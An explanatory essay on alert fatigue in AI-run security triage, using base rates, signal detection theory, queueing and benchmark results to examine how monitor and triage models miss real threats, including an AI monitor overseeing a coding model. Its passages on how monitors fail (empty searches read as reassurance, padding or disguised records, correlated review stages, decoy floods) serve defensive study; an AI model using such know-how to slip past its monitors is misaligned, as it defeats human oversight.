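# Alert fatigue when the triage agent is a language model

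## How alert triage works, and what fatigue means for people and for models

Alert triage means sorting automated warnings into those that deserve a closer look and those that do not. Teams that defend computer networks do it around the clock, because their monitoring software raises far more warnings than there are attacks. Alert fatigue occurs when people have seen so many false alarms that they become less likely to respond to a warning that matters. Security companies and AI developers increasingly give the sorting to a language model, an AI system that can read a warning, look up evidence and write a verdict. Tiredness is only part of the problem in people, and perhaps not the largest part, so a model could still be prone to the other parts even though it does not get tired.

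### One alert, from monitor to verdict

In a security operations center (SOC), monitors (rules, classifiers or models) watch activity and raise an alert when something looks wrong. The alerts and their underlying logs are gathered in a security information and event management system (SIEM), where a tier-1 analyst picks them up. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) describes a case from a European SOC in which 15 alerts, based on 2,034 events logged over four hours, looked like port scanning, the probing of machines for open connections that often comes before a break-in. The analyst had to find out whose address the scanning came from. The asset database listed it as the company's own vulnerability scanner, so the right verdict was to close the alerts as benign. Without that entry, the traffic would have looked like an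 intruder mapping the network, and the analyst would have had good reason to escalate it to tier 2 for a full investigation.

A triage agent is a language model that does the work of a tier-1 analyst. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment for this work. The agent starts with only one alert. It can search the security records for an address or a user name, pull up other alerts from the same rule or machine, count how often something has happened, and identify machines. It decides when it has enough information, then closes or escalates the alert and gives a reason.

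The same process applies when the monitored system is another AI. Suppose a company lets a model write code on its servers, and the model opens a file of passwords while repairing a failing test. A monitor, perhaps a smaller and cheaper model, scores each action and flags this one. The triage agent reads the flag, the task and the record of what the coding model did, then judges whether the task called for opening that file. If so, the agent closes the flag; otherwise it sends the case to a person, who can stop the run. Much of the evidence here is text that the coding model itself wrote, which is less often true of a firewall log.

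### Measuring the verdicts

A triage agent can escalate a real threat (a true positive) or close it (a false negative). It can also escalate benign activity (a false positive) or close it (a true negative). In an invented example, 10,000 alerts arrive in one day and 100 of them concern real threats, so the base rate is 1%. The agent escalates 600 alerts, including 90 of the 100 that concern real threats. Four of the measures that Tsegai and colleagues use then have the following values.

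| Measure | Calculation | Invented day |
|---|---|---|
| False-negative rate: share of real threats that the agent closes | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| Precision: share of escalations that concern a real threat | 90 of 600 | 15% |
| Investigation load: share of all alerts that the agent escalates | 600 of 10,000 | 6% |
| Reliability of closures: share of closed alerts that are benign | 9,390 of 9,400 | 99.9% |

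No single row is enough to judge an agent. An agent that closed every alert unread would have an investigation load of zero and a closure reliability of 99%, but it would miss every attack, which only the false-negative rate would show. Its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, would be 99%, higher than the working agent's 94.8%.

Two agents can also differ in false-negative rate because one has poorer discrimination, meaning it is worse at telling real threats from benign activity wherever it sets its escalation threshold. Or one may have a stricter criterion, meaning it discriminates just as well but requires more evidence before it escalates. A stricter criterion lowers the investigation load but raises the false-negative rate. Poorer discrimination leads to more false negatives, false positives, or both, and no choice of threshold fully makes up for it. A claim that triage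 "gets worse" under load could refer to either poorer discrimination or a stricter criterion.

Wrongly closing an alert does more harm than wrongly escalating one, mainly because often nobody looks at a closed alert again. A person reviews an escalated alert and can correct the mistake, losing only some time. According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that investigate security incidents, an attacker who is missed keeps access and can steal data, move to other machines or install ways to get back in later. Its score therefore weights detecting real incidents three times as heavily as dismissing benign alerts. The benchmark also sets the human standard, for experienced tier-2 analysts, at roughly 85–90% of real incidents detected and 70–80% of false alarms rejected.

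Still, people have to review all 510 wrong escalations in the invented day, and enough of these will cause the fatigue that the agent was meant to prevent.

### Fatigue in people

The best-known figure about SOC alerts, that 99% of them are false, was one lead analyst's estimate. It comes from *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), which draws on interviews with 21 practitioners in seven SOCs and a survey of 20, but later papers, including *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025), cite it as an empirical rate. One survey respondent also reported one real threat per 100 alerts investigated, but another reported 50 genuine alerts in 200. Most of the alerts that analysts called false positives were benign triggers, in which the rule matched what it was written to detect but the activity was legitimate. Others came from badly written rules. One customer sold a piece of furniture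 called a drop table, and every sale set off the alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a database command.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 115 million network alerts from one SOC over four years for *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. According to the summary in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), only about 0.01% of the SOC's daily alerts were linked to a true attack. This SOC may not be typical, but a base rate near 0.01% makes high precision very hard to reach.

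Hospitals have studied the problem for longer. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) counted more than 2.5 million alarms in five intensive care units over 31 days. Audible alarms came to 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Specialist nurses checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and found 88.8% false. Even among 168 true alarms for one dangerous rhythm, 93% ended too quickly to need treatment, which makes them roughly equivalent to benign triggers. The paper also describes a patient's death in 2010 after repeated low-heart-rate alarms that no one on the unit remembered hearing. More recently, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mainly negative effects in 30 of the 48 studies of alerting it reviewed, and in some cases staff had switched the alarms off.

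The evidence that alert fatigue involves actual tiredness is thinner than the name suggests. Ndichu and colleagues include a fall in accuracy over a shift in their formal definition of alert fatigue, along with the share of alerts that get no verdict and the share of benign alerts that analysts judge malicious. But the support they cite for the fall in accuracy is analysts' own impressions and practitioners' reports. The 20 Australian junior doctors interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) did mention mood, shift type and time of day. However, *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) followed 112 primary care clinicians through some 1.3 million on-screen reminders and found no link between how many patients a clinician saw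 and how many reminders the clinician accepted. This doesn't rule tiredness out, because patients per year is a crude measure of exhaustion at the end of a long day.

Learned distrust is a better-supported cause. Designers set alarm thresholds low because they fear missing an emergency, so most alarms are false, and operators learn to respond more slowly or not at all. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the cry-wolf phenomenon. Ancker and colleagues found that acceptance of reminders dropped by 10% with each five-percentage-point increase in the share that were repeats (same clinician, same patient, same year). Some doctors told Newton and colleagues that they recognized alerts by title or color and dismissed them without reading further.

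The pattern isn't universal. Participants in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* ignored reliable and unreliable warnings about equally, and in the primary care study, acceptance of six newly launched reminders did not decline over the following months. Some of this distrust is also accurate. Someone who has seen 99 benign alerts out of 100 is right to expect the next one to be benign, and the harm comes when they rely on that expectation instead of reading the alert.

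Lack of time can also ruin triage, even when the analyst is rested and trusts the alerts. Some SOCs judge their staff by the number of tickets they close, and an analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that when a rule fires constantly, nobody has time to review all the results. People cope by skimming, sorting by the tool's severity score, or suppressing whole classes of alert. Lack of time probably also explains the strongest effect in the primary care study, where the likelihood that a clinician would accept a given reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit. This is a correlation across clinicians, and those with more reminders may have had harder patients, although the analysis adjusted for how ill the patients were.

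The causes mix in practice. In 2013 attackers broke into the retailer Target's network, and a newly installed detection tool detected their malware. Tier 1 analysts in Bangalore correctly escalated the alarm to a second SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action, and the threat got through. The security team had also turned off the tool's ability to delete malicious files automatically, a common choice where people distrust the alarms.

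Human analysts make mistakes even when they have few alerts to handle. When Moosmann and colleagues gave 12 full-time analysts six cases from their own SOC, 83% of the verdicts were correct but only 39% of the explanations identified the actual cause.

### What could carry over to a model

Tiredness has no obvious counterpart in a language model. Unless someone retrains it, the model applies the same parameters to its thousandth alert as to its first. Learned distrust requires memory, and a model's only memory is its context, meaning all the text before it when it gives a verdict. An operator can start a fresh context for every alert, with no earlier alerts or verdicts in it. In CORTEX, a system in which several model agents divide up the triage of one alert, Wei and colleagues gave each alert its own temporary session and passed nothing from one session to the next. A long queue can't wear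 down an agent built that way, but something like alert fatigue could still arise by other means.

Earlier alerts can affect later ones most directly through a shared context. Operators may put several alerts in one prompt to save money (batching), or keep one session running through a shift. The model then reads its earlier verdicts, which may shift later ones, an effect known as carry-over. Several agents working on a single alert can have a similar problem if they all write to the same record. Tsegai and colleagues cite studies in which agents conform to earlier answers and an early error spreads through the shared record, but those studies tested general reasoning, not triage.

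Stored past cases can give a model memory of earlier alerts even if it starts every session without any. Storing them is useful because recognizing a benign trigger takes local knowledge. Alahmadi and colleagues recommend that machine-learning tools learn from analysts' feedback which correct matches an organization regards as harmless. But a library of past closures is also a record of false alarms, and if one of the closures was wrong, the missed attack becomes a precedent for closing the next one like it.

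A triage agent with a fresh context doesn't see earlier verdicts, but noise from the alert stream can still reach it through the evidence it gathers. The agent searches the logs, and two of the tools in the test environment described above retrieve related alerts and count them over a chosen period. On a noisy day, the same searches return more material, most of it irrelevant. The extra material could hide the one line that matters, and the agent could treat a high count of similar alerts as a reason to close the one it is investigating.

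For a language model, the equivalent of an analyst's lack of time is a lack of computing budget. CORTEX used 23,600 tokens (the word fragments providers use to meter a model's work) per alert and took a median of 152 seconds, compared with 4,152 tokens and 45 seconds for a single model with the same tools. At 10,000 alerts a day, CORTEX would need 236 million tokens and about 18 copies running continuously. Unlike a team of analysts, the system can be expanded overnight if there is money to pay for it. Otherwise, the operator has to allow fewer searches per alert, switch to a cheaper model or leave some alerts unread, much as an overloaded SOC does.

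In the last route, the agent's criterion for escalating an alert shifts with the base rate of real threats. The agent may be told that most alerts are benign, trained on mostly benign examples, or told to escalate fewer alerts after reviewers complain about the load. It then closes more real threats, although it can distinguish them from benign alerts as well as before. This isn't necessarily a malfunction, because requiring more evidence for a rarer event can be reasonable, depending on how much harm a missed threat would do. An operator can limit the damage with a closing policy, a fixed rule outside the model on which alerts it may close. The policy would not restore a lost ability to distinguish threats, but it could send the hardest alerts to people.

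Vendors tend to treat it as settled that AI triage stays consistent as alerts accumulate. In *The hidden cost of alert fatigue (and how agentic MDR fixes it)* (Scholes, 2026), the security company Expel promises the same queries, supporting lookups and verdict criteria for the thousandth alert as for the first, with consistent depth at any volume. Expel concedes that AI will not eliminate fatigue outright and still needs tuning and validation. The article's evidence is about speed and coverage. Expel says its agent analyzes every alert and an investigation takes about three minutes instead of thirty, but the article gives no false-negative rate at any volume.

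An agent with a fresh context and an ample budget can plausibly follow the same procedure for every alert. That doesn't establish that it is equally reliable on every alert, because the same queries return different evidence when the network is noisier. One could test its reliability by keeping the real threats fixed, varying the number and kind of alerts around them, and counting how many of the threats the agent closes.

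## What probability theory predicts when real threats are rare

A longer queue doesn't make a triage agent less accurate if the agent judges each alert the same way regardless of queue length. If it escalates 95% of real threats and 5% of benign alerts, doubling the queue with the same mix of alerts doubles the escalations and leaves the false-negative rate at 5%. But when a queue grows, real threats usually make up a smaller share of it, and the people who review escalations usually run out of time. We can work out the effects of both changes with basic probability theory, before looking at any language model.

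### Precision and the base rate

Write π for the base rate, h for the detection rate (the share of real threats that the agent escalates) and f for the false-alarm rate (the share of benign alerts that it escalates). Real threats that the agent escalates then make up πh of all alerts, and benign alerts that it escalates make up (1 − π)f. Precision is the first as a share of both:

precision = πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

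This is Bayes' theorem, which is easier to use in odds form. The odds that an escalation is real equal the odds that any alert is real, multiplied by h/f.

Suppose 10,000 alerts arrive in a day and 10 of them are real. An agent with the rates above escalates 9.5 of the real ones on average and 499.5 of the other 9,990. That makes 509 escalations, of which 1.9% are real. Better detection would barely raise precision, since an agent that caught all ten threats would still have a precision under 2%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 16%.

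Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes a small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000 records. Even a detector that never misses an intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only around 2% are real, "by which time", Axelsson wrote, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". He concluded that the false-alarm rate, rather than the ability to recognize attacks, limits such a detector's usefulness.

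Those figures were assumptions about raw records. A triage agent works on alerts, which a monitor has already selected, so its base rate should be higher, but it can still be very low. The SOC that Yang and colleagues studied, at a US supercomputing center, receives 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day and has a base rate of about 0.01%. At that rate, about one in 530 of the example agent's escalations would be real.

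The 0.01% depends heavily on what counts as a real threat. Yang and colleagues counted only successful compromises. At least another 27% of the alerts came from failed attacks, and 49% were benign triggers. If failed attacks also count as real threats, the same agent's precision rises to about 88%. It also matters whether one counts alerts or attacks. One intruder who took over a database server in November 2021 set off about 1,100 alerts, 1,069 of them for login attempts from that server. An agent could wrongly close several of these and still catch the attack, unless the same mistake led it to close them all. No triage agent could have caught 4 of the 11 attacks in the period from network alerts.

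Alert counts are just as hard to compare. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of language models in SOCs, cites both a median of roughly 100 alerts a day per organization and reports of well over 10,000.

Test sets contain a far higher proportion of real threats than this. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tests triage on one set of 100 alerts, half of them real, and another of 35 alerts, 5 of them real. The example agent's precision would be 95% on the first set and 76% on the second, compared with 1.9% in the field, even though its abilities are the same in each case.

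### Discrimination and criterion in numbers

Signal detection theory gives a way to measure the difference between a poor judge and a reluctant one. It assumes that a judge boils each case down to a single amount of evidence and escalates when that amount passes a threshold. Benign alerts usually yield less evidence than real ones, but the two distributions overlap, so some mistakes are unavoidable. In the simplest version, the equal-variance normal model, both distributions are bell curves of the same width. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

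d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ (z(h) + z(f))

The function z converts a share into the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.05) is −1.64. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those centers, and a positive c means the judge requires more evidence.

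The example agent, with a d′ of 3.29 and a c of zero, is very good at telling real threats from harmless alerts. The human standard in *SIR-Bench* works out to a d′ of about 1.6 to 2.1.

Accuracy can hide the difference between how well a model tells cases apart (d′) and how readily it acts (its criterion). On a benchmark of when to call a software tool, Dong and colleagues found nearly equal balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on cases that need the tool and accuracy on cases that don't) for two small models, gemma-2-9b at 0.65 and Phi-3.5-mini at 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples. The researchers also shifted the criterion of four open models without a significant change in d′, by training them on the outputs of copies whose internal activations they had nudged toward acting.

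*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a shift in criterion among models that check other models' work. Five overseers (two versions of Claude Opus, and the open-weight models MiniMax M2.5, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-Next 80B) judged restaurant recommendations, half of which contained a planted error. The evidence of the error was always in view. Some recommendations came with an account of how carefully the assistant had checked its work. Pooled accuracy was 80% with no account and 70% with the most elaborate one. The overseers had not become worse at telling sound recommendations from flawed ones, since d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68. They had become more suspicious, and wrongly rejected 60% of the sound recommendations instead of 39%. Nearly all of the change came from the three open-weight models. Alert fatigue would be a shift in the opposite direction, but the same measurements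 would reveal it.

The equal-variance model is only an approximation for language models. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, fitted signal detection theory to three small models answering factual questions and found that the evidence for correct answers was more spread out than the evidence for wrong ones in every condition. The second digit of the calculations below therefore deserves little weight.

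### More alerts with the same number of escalations

Now let the queue grow to 20,000 alerts with the same ten real threats, while the reviewers can still take only 509 escalations. The agent has to cut its false-alarm rate to 2.5%, and the only way to do that with its discrimination unchanged is to demand more evidence. The threshold rises from 1.64 to 1.96 standard deviations above the average benign alert. Real threats average 3.29, so the share that falls short of the threshold rises from 5% to about 9%. Further growth costs more:

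| Alerts a day | Benign alerts escalated | Real threats closed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 20,000 | 2.5% | 9% |
| 40,000 | 1.25% | 15% |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 24% |

The agent's ability to tell real threats from benign alerts is the same in every row. A weaker judge would close more real threats under the same cap. One in the middle of the human range, who catches 87.5% of real threats and rejects 75% of benign alerts, would go from closing 12.5% of real threats to closing 25% when the queue doubles. Unequal variances change the size of the effect but not its direction. If the evidence for real threats is as spread out as it was in some of Cacioli's conditions (a ratio of 0.6 between the widths), the figure in the second row of the table is 7% instead of 9%.

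### The threshold that costs least

Even without an external cap on escalations, a judge that weighs the costs correctly will close a larger share of real threats as they become rarer.

Let a missed threat cost M and a needless escalation cost F. If p is the probability that an alert is real given its evidence, closing it costs pM on average and escalating it costs (1 − p)F. Escalation is the cheaper choice when the first exceeds the second. By Bayes' theorem, that happens when the evidence is more likely to come from a real threat than from a benign alert by at least the factor

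β = ((1 − π)/π) × (F/M)

*Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) gives a fuller version that also assigns a value to each correct decision. The rule is the same if M and F stand for the difference in value between getting a case wrong and getting it right. In the equal-variance normal model, the best threshold is d′/2 + ln(β)/d′ above the average benign alert.

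With ten real threats in 10,000 alerts, the example agent's threshold is the best one if missing a threat is 999 times as bad as escalating an alert needlessly. If that ratio stays the same but the base rate falls tenfold, to the 0.01% that Yang and colleagues measured, the best threshold moves from 1.64 to 2.35. The false-alarm rate drops to 1%, and the agent closes 17% of real threats instead of 5%, even though it makes no errors of reasoning. If the queue only doubles, the best policy is to close 7.6% of threats and send people about 644 alerts, so the cap of 509 in the table is somewhat too tight.

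Whether extra suspicion is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on how harmful a missed threat is relative to a false alarm, and a ratio that justifies it on a balanced test may be far too small in the field. Chen and colleagues calculated that the extra suspicion they observed, in a test where half the cases contained errors, would be worthwhile once a missed error was about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. At a base rate of 0.1%, a missed error would have to be about 15,000 times as harmful.

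People shift their threshold in the predicted direction. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% in an artificial baggage-screening task raised the miss rate fourfold. People are worse at finding the best threshold, and Lynn and colleagues note that they do not easily adapt it to the payoffs. Language models may not find it either. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found that six base models adjusted too little to a stated base rate, while most of their post-trained versions adjusted too much.

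### Telling a stricter criterion from a real loss of ability

A rising false-negative rate is compatible with both explanations, but the false-alarm rate can distinguish them. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) makes this point about people who watch a screen for rare events and detect fewer of them over time. False alarms fall along with detections if the watchers have become stricter, but rise if they have become worse at telling the rare events from everything else. In the doubled queue above, the false-negative rate rose from 5% to 9% while the false-alarm rate halved, which indicates a stricter criterion. If both error rates had risen to 9%, d′ would have dropped from 3.29 to about 2.7.

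The test fails when there are almost no false alarms to begin with, because they cannot fall much further. Skinner and Giesbrecht think this has made decades of research on attention harder to interpret. It is less of a problem in alert triage, where thousands of benign alerts a day are enough to measure even a tiny false-alarm rate, but real threats are scarce. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 9% at the usual significance level, an experimenter would need roughly 600 real threats at each volume, or two months of the example queue. Planting known threats shortens the experiment, but it also raises the base rate, and an agent that detects the change may relax its criterion.

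Rarity can also make people, at least, worse at telling real threats from false alarms. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* attributes the usual effect of rare targets to a stricter criterion, but it also cites eye-tracking work in which searchers looked at fewer objects per image when targets were rare. Those searchers had less evidence to judge by. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) recounts a 2012 study by Dutt and colleagues, who trained people on simulated alarms of which either 52% or 12% were real, then tested everyone on a set in which 32% were real. Those who had trained with more real threats caught more of them and also raised fewer false alarms. A change of criterion can't produce both improvements, so they had learned to discriminate better, perhaps because they had seen more examples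 of real threats.

### Why a second stage gains less than it should

Security teams hope to escape the base-rate problem by checking actions twice, first with a cheap monitor and then with a triage agent that reviews whatever the monitor flags. In theory, this greatly improves precision. If 10 of 10,000 actions are real threats, and the monitor flags 95% of the threats and 5% of the other actions, it produces 509 alerts. If the triage agent has the same rates on those alerts, it escalates 34 of them, and precision rises from 1.9% to 27%. However, the two stages together miss almost 10% of threats, because each one misses 5% of the threats that reach it.

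The weak step is "the same rates on those alerts". The 9,500 benign actions that looked harmless never reach the agent. It sees the 500 that looked most like attacks, and if it bases its verdicts on much the same features as the monitor did, they will look like attacks to it too. The gain depends on how far the mistakes of the two stages coincide:

| Relation between the two stages' evidence | Escalations | Share real |
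|---|---|---|
| Independent, given the truth | 34 | 27% |
| Correlation of 0.5, given the truth | about 130 | 7% |
| Identical | 509 | 1.9% |

The second stage achieves nothing in the last row. The remedy is new evidence, such as the asset database that identified the company's own scanner in Moosmann and colleagues' case. A second opinion on the old evidence, particularly from a similar model, helps much less. Xu (2026) reports in *The Oversight Gap* that two leading language models checked an early version of the paper's benchmark and approved all 40 parts. A simple statistical test then showed that the wrong answer was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. Both models had missed this flaw, which invalidated three of the paper's findings.

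A strict first stage can make real threats common among the alerts that reach the language model. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a simulation in which 57% of those alerts were real. Wrong closures are then a much larger problem than false alarms, and the model closed real attacks often enough that the paper called it a risky filter.

### The most that any judge could achieve

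Every judge has a ceiling set by its evidence. Xu uses a classical result to express it. Let P₁ be the distribution of everything a judge sees when an alert is real, and P₀ the distribution when it is benign. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one set of possible inputs. It is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 1 when they never overlap. Then for any judge at all,

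balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁)

If a judge escalates the set of inputs E, its balanced accuracy is ½[P₁(E) + 1 − P₀(E)], or ½ + ½[P₁(E) − P₀(E)]. TV is the largest value of P₁(E) − P₀(E) over all sets E, so balanced accuracy cannot exceed ½ + ½TV. A judge reaches this limit by escalating exactly those inputs that are more probable under P₁. The example agent does so, with a TV of 0.90 and a balanced accuracy of 95%. The base rate does not appear in the formula, so the rarity of threats does not by itself change the limit.

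Padding an alert with text unrelated to whether the threat is real cannot lower an ideal judge's accuracy. If someone attaches ten pages of random log lines to every alert, real or benign, an ideal judge can ignore them and decide as before. If a real model does worse on the longer alert, as some do in experiments on length, it has failed to use evidence that was still in the alert.

Irrelevant events leave an ideal judge's ceiling unchanged only if two conditions hold. First, the judge must still receive the relevant evidence. If a search tool returns only the first 25 events, irrelevant ones can push out the one that matters, which lowers the ceiling. In the *Dynamic Reasoning* simulation, which showed the model at most 25 events per alert, at least 6 of the 65 alerts about scored attacks reached it with no events from the attack. Second, the padding must not depend on whether the alert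 is a real attack. If an attacker pads only the attacks, the padding gives an ideal judge an extra clue. But an attacker who makes an attack's records resemble ordinary work brings P₁ closer to P₀, which makes the attack harder for any judge to detect.

Models can score far below the ceiling even without padding. Xu tested nine models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on finding leaks of one customer's data to another. Half of the cases contained a leak. In the easiest version, the leaked value was obviously the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program got every case right, while the models averaged 60.9%. In a similar comparison, telling the models what to check raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%, so most of the shortfall did not come from a lack of ability.

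### When alerts pile up

All of this assumes that a person or system reviews every alert. If an average of λ alerts arrive per hour and the team can handle μ per hour, the backlog stays bounded only if λ is less than μ. *Two Can Play That Game* (2018), a study of attacks on an alert-inspection system, uses a setup that is barely stable, with 1,919 alerts arriving per hour and capacity for 1,920. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and one pooled server, an alert spends an average of 1/(μ − λ) hours in the system, which here is one hour. If arrivals rise by 5%, the backlog grows by about 2,300 alerts a day until the team finds more capacity. The analysts in that setup spend only 80% of their time on alerts, so they have some time in reserve.

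Average alert rates can mislead. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) argues that the most serious failures come from sudden surges, when queues build up and analysts set the wrong priorities, rather than from the usual background rate.

An AI triage system has one queue of alerts waiting for the model and another of escalations waiting for people. Spending more money can shorten the first. In the second, at an assumed 20 minutes each, the 509 escalations in the example would fill 21 eight-hour shifts. When either queue overflows, the operator can let alerts wait, drop some unread, or review each one less thoroughly. Waiting is harmless only while the delay is shorter than the time an intruder needs. *RADAMS* (2021), a model of attacks that flood operators with decoy alerts, includes all three options: a maximum allowable delay for each kind of alert, alerts that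 nobody inspects, and responses that are inadequate because the inspection was too short.

Suppose the triage agent can fully review 10,000 alerts a day and 20,000 arrive. If it lets the rest wait, the backlog grows by 10,000 a day. If it drops half at random, it misses the half of real threats it never reads and 5% of the others, or 52.5% in all. Dropping the alerts with the lowest monitor scores would do better, to the extent that the scores predict real threats. The agent could also review every alert with half the effort. If an investigation consists of many independent and equally informative pieces of evidence, halving their number divides d′ by the square root of two, from 3.29 to 2.33, and with a neutral criterion both error rates rise to about 12%. The agent then misses far fewer real threats than if it dropped alerts at random, but it sends people about 2,450 benign alerts a day,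 compared with 1,000 if it had reviewed all 20,000 in full.

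## Benchmarks in which a model investigates one alert at a time

A triage agent can close real threats even when it sees each alert in a fresh session, with no queue or earlier verdicts in its context. Its miss rate under these conditions is the baseline for measuring alert fatigue. If an agent misses 40% of attacks when it sees alerts one at a time, a 40% miss rate on a busy day does not show that volume did any harm. Published baseline miss rates range from zero to more than 90%, partly because the models differ and partly because the tests do.

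### Five methods on the same alerts

The most detailed baseline comes from ALERT-BENCH, a test environment built by Tsegai and colleagues. They replayed four days of logs from a public dataset through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, whose rules raised alerts. They then drew a fixed sample of 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack, a base rate of 18%. Almost all of the 225 came from an attacker exploring a web server, with 126 from guessing directory names and 94 from probing a WordPress site for weaknesses. Three came from a scan for running services, and two from someone gaining administrator rights.

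The model was GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, so newer models may well do better. It processed the whole sample once with each of five methods.

| Method | Procedure | Attack alerts closed | Benign alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Up to three searches, then a verdict | 40.4% | 1 |
| ReAct | Up to five searches, each chosen in light of the last result | about 52% | about 15 |
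| Self-Consistency | Three separate ReAct investigations, then a majority vote | 54.2% | about 3 |
| Self-Refine | An investigation, then a critique and revision of the verdict | about 51% | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) | An investigation, then checking questions, answers and a revision | 70.2% | about 69 |

The paper reports many of its results as F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate), and the approximate figures in the table are calculated from these scores.

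Direct-Prompt closed 91 attack alerts but escalated only one benign alert. In the equal-variance model, that corresponds to a d′ of about 3.3, as good as the example agent in the previous section, but with a criterion of about 1.4 instead of zero. One false alarm is too few for a precise estimate. Still, GPT-4.1's errors seem to have come more from too high a threshold for escalating than from an inability to tell attacks from ordinary activity.

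Extra computing did not help, so operators who use more of it per alert won't necessarily miss fewer threats. Self-Consistency used 28,002 tokens per alert, compared with 5,075 for Direct-Prompt, but missed 31 more attack alerts. CoVe used the most tokens and performed worst.

The methods also missed different attacks. All five closed the same 26 attack alerts, but each of the other 199 was escalated by at least one method. An operator who ran all five and escalated whenever any of them did would have had a false-negative rate of 11.6%, but would also have sent people about 27% of all alerts. GPT-4.1 could therefore detect most of the missed attacks with the same search tools.

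### Empty searches read as reassurance

The transcripts show that the agents wrongly closed attack alerts much more often when their searches found nothing. GPT-4.1 with ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the rates were 80.0% and 27.6%. Across the five methods, 211 of the 602 wrong closures followed investigations that found no records.

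An empty search is sometimes good evidence that an alert is harmless, such as when the alert suggests a stolen password and the agent finds no logins from unfamiliar addresses. But a scanning tool requests many different pages, often once each, so a search for one of those pages may find only the original alert. For this kind of attack, the alert's own text may be the only clue, and an empty search is very weak evidence that the alert is harmless.

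In the data from Tsegai and colleagues, investigations that found no records led to 937 correct closures and 211 wrong ones, so 18.4% of the alerts closed this way were attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so an alert closed after a fruitless search was about as likely to be an attack as one picked at random. If only one alert in a thousand were an attack, the same habit would produce closures that were right about 99.9% of the time, and anyone who tracked only the share of correct closures would not notice the problem.

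This is only a correlation. Some attack alerts may both look harmless and leave few traces, in which case the empty search would not have caused the model's error. The researchers use benign alerts as a control, because the agent's closure rate for those differed by at most 2.8 percentage points when a search came back empty. That is weak support, since GPT-4.1 closed nearly all benign alerts and had little room to close more. A comparison between two methods is more convincing. Of the 120 attack alerts for which both methods found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79. ReAct seems to have done worse overall mainly because its searches more often found nothing. Settling the question would require removing records at random and checking whether the verdicts changed.

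Even if the effect is causal, it isn't a form of alert fatigue. A noisier network would probably make empty searches rarer, because almost any query would match something.

### Second looks and one-sided effort

Asking the model to check its own work made its verdicts less accurate. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) corrected 25 and made 132 correct ones wrong.

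The two reviews shifted verdicts in opposite directions, but both increased missed attacks and false alarms. Self-Refine mostly turned closures into escalations. Its false alarms rose from 8 to 65, and it caught about six fewer attack alerts than before its review. CoVe turned 79 escalations into closures. The number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67, and its false alarms rose from about 16 to about 69. A looser criterion for Self-Refine and a stricter one for CoVe therefore cannot alone explain the results. Discrimination, measured by d′, fell from about 2.5 to 1.5 for Self-Refine and from about 2.2 to 1.0 for CoVe.

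One likely reason is that the model seldom gathered new evidence during the review. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, it retrieved no new record and only reinterpreted what was already in its context. An agent that keeps one session open through a shift would also be reading its own earlier reasoning, but each of these reviews concerned a single alert, so they are at most weak evidence of what happens across alerts.

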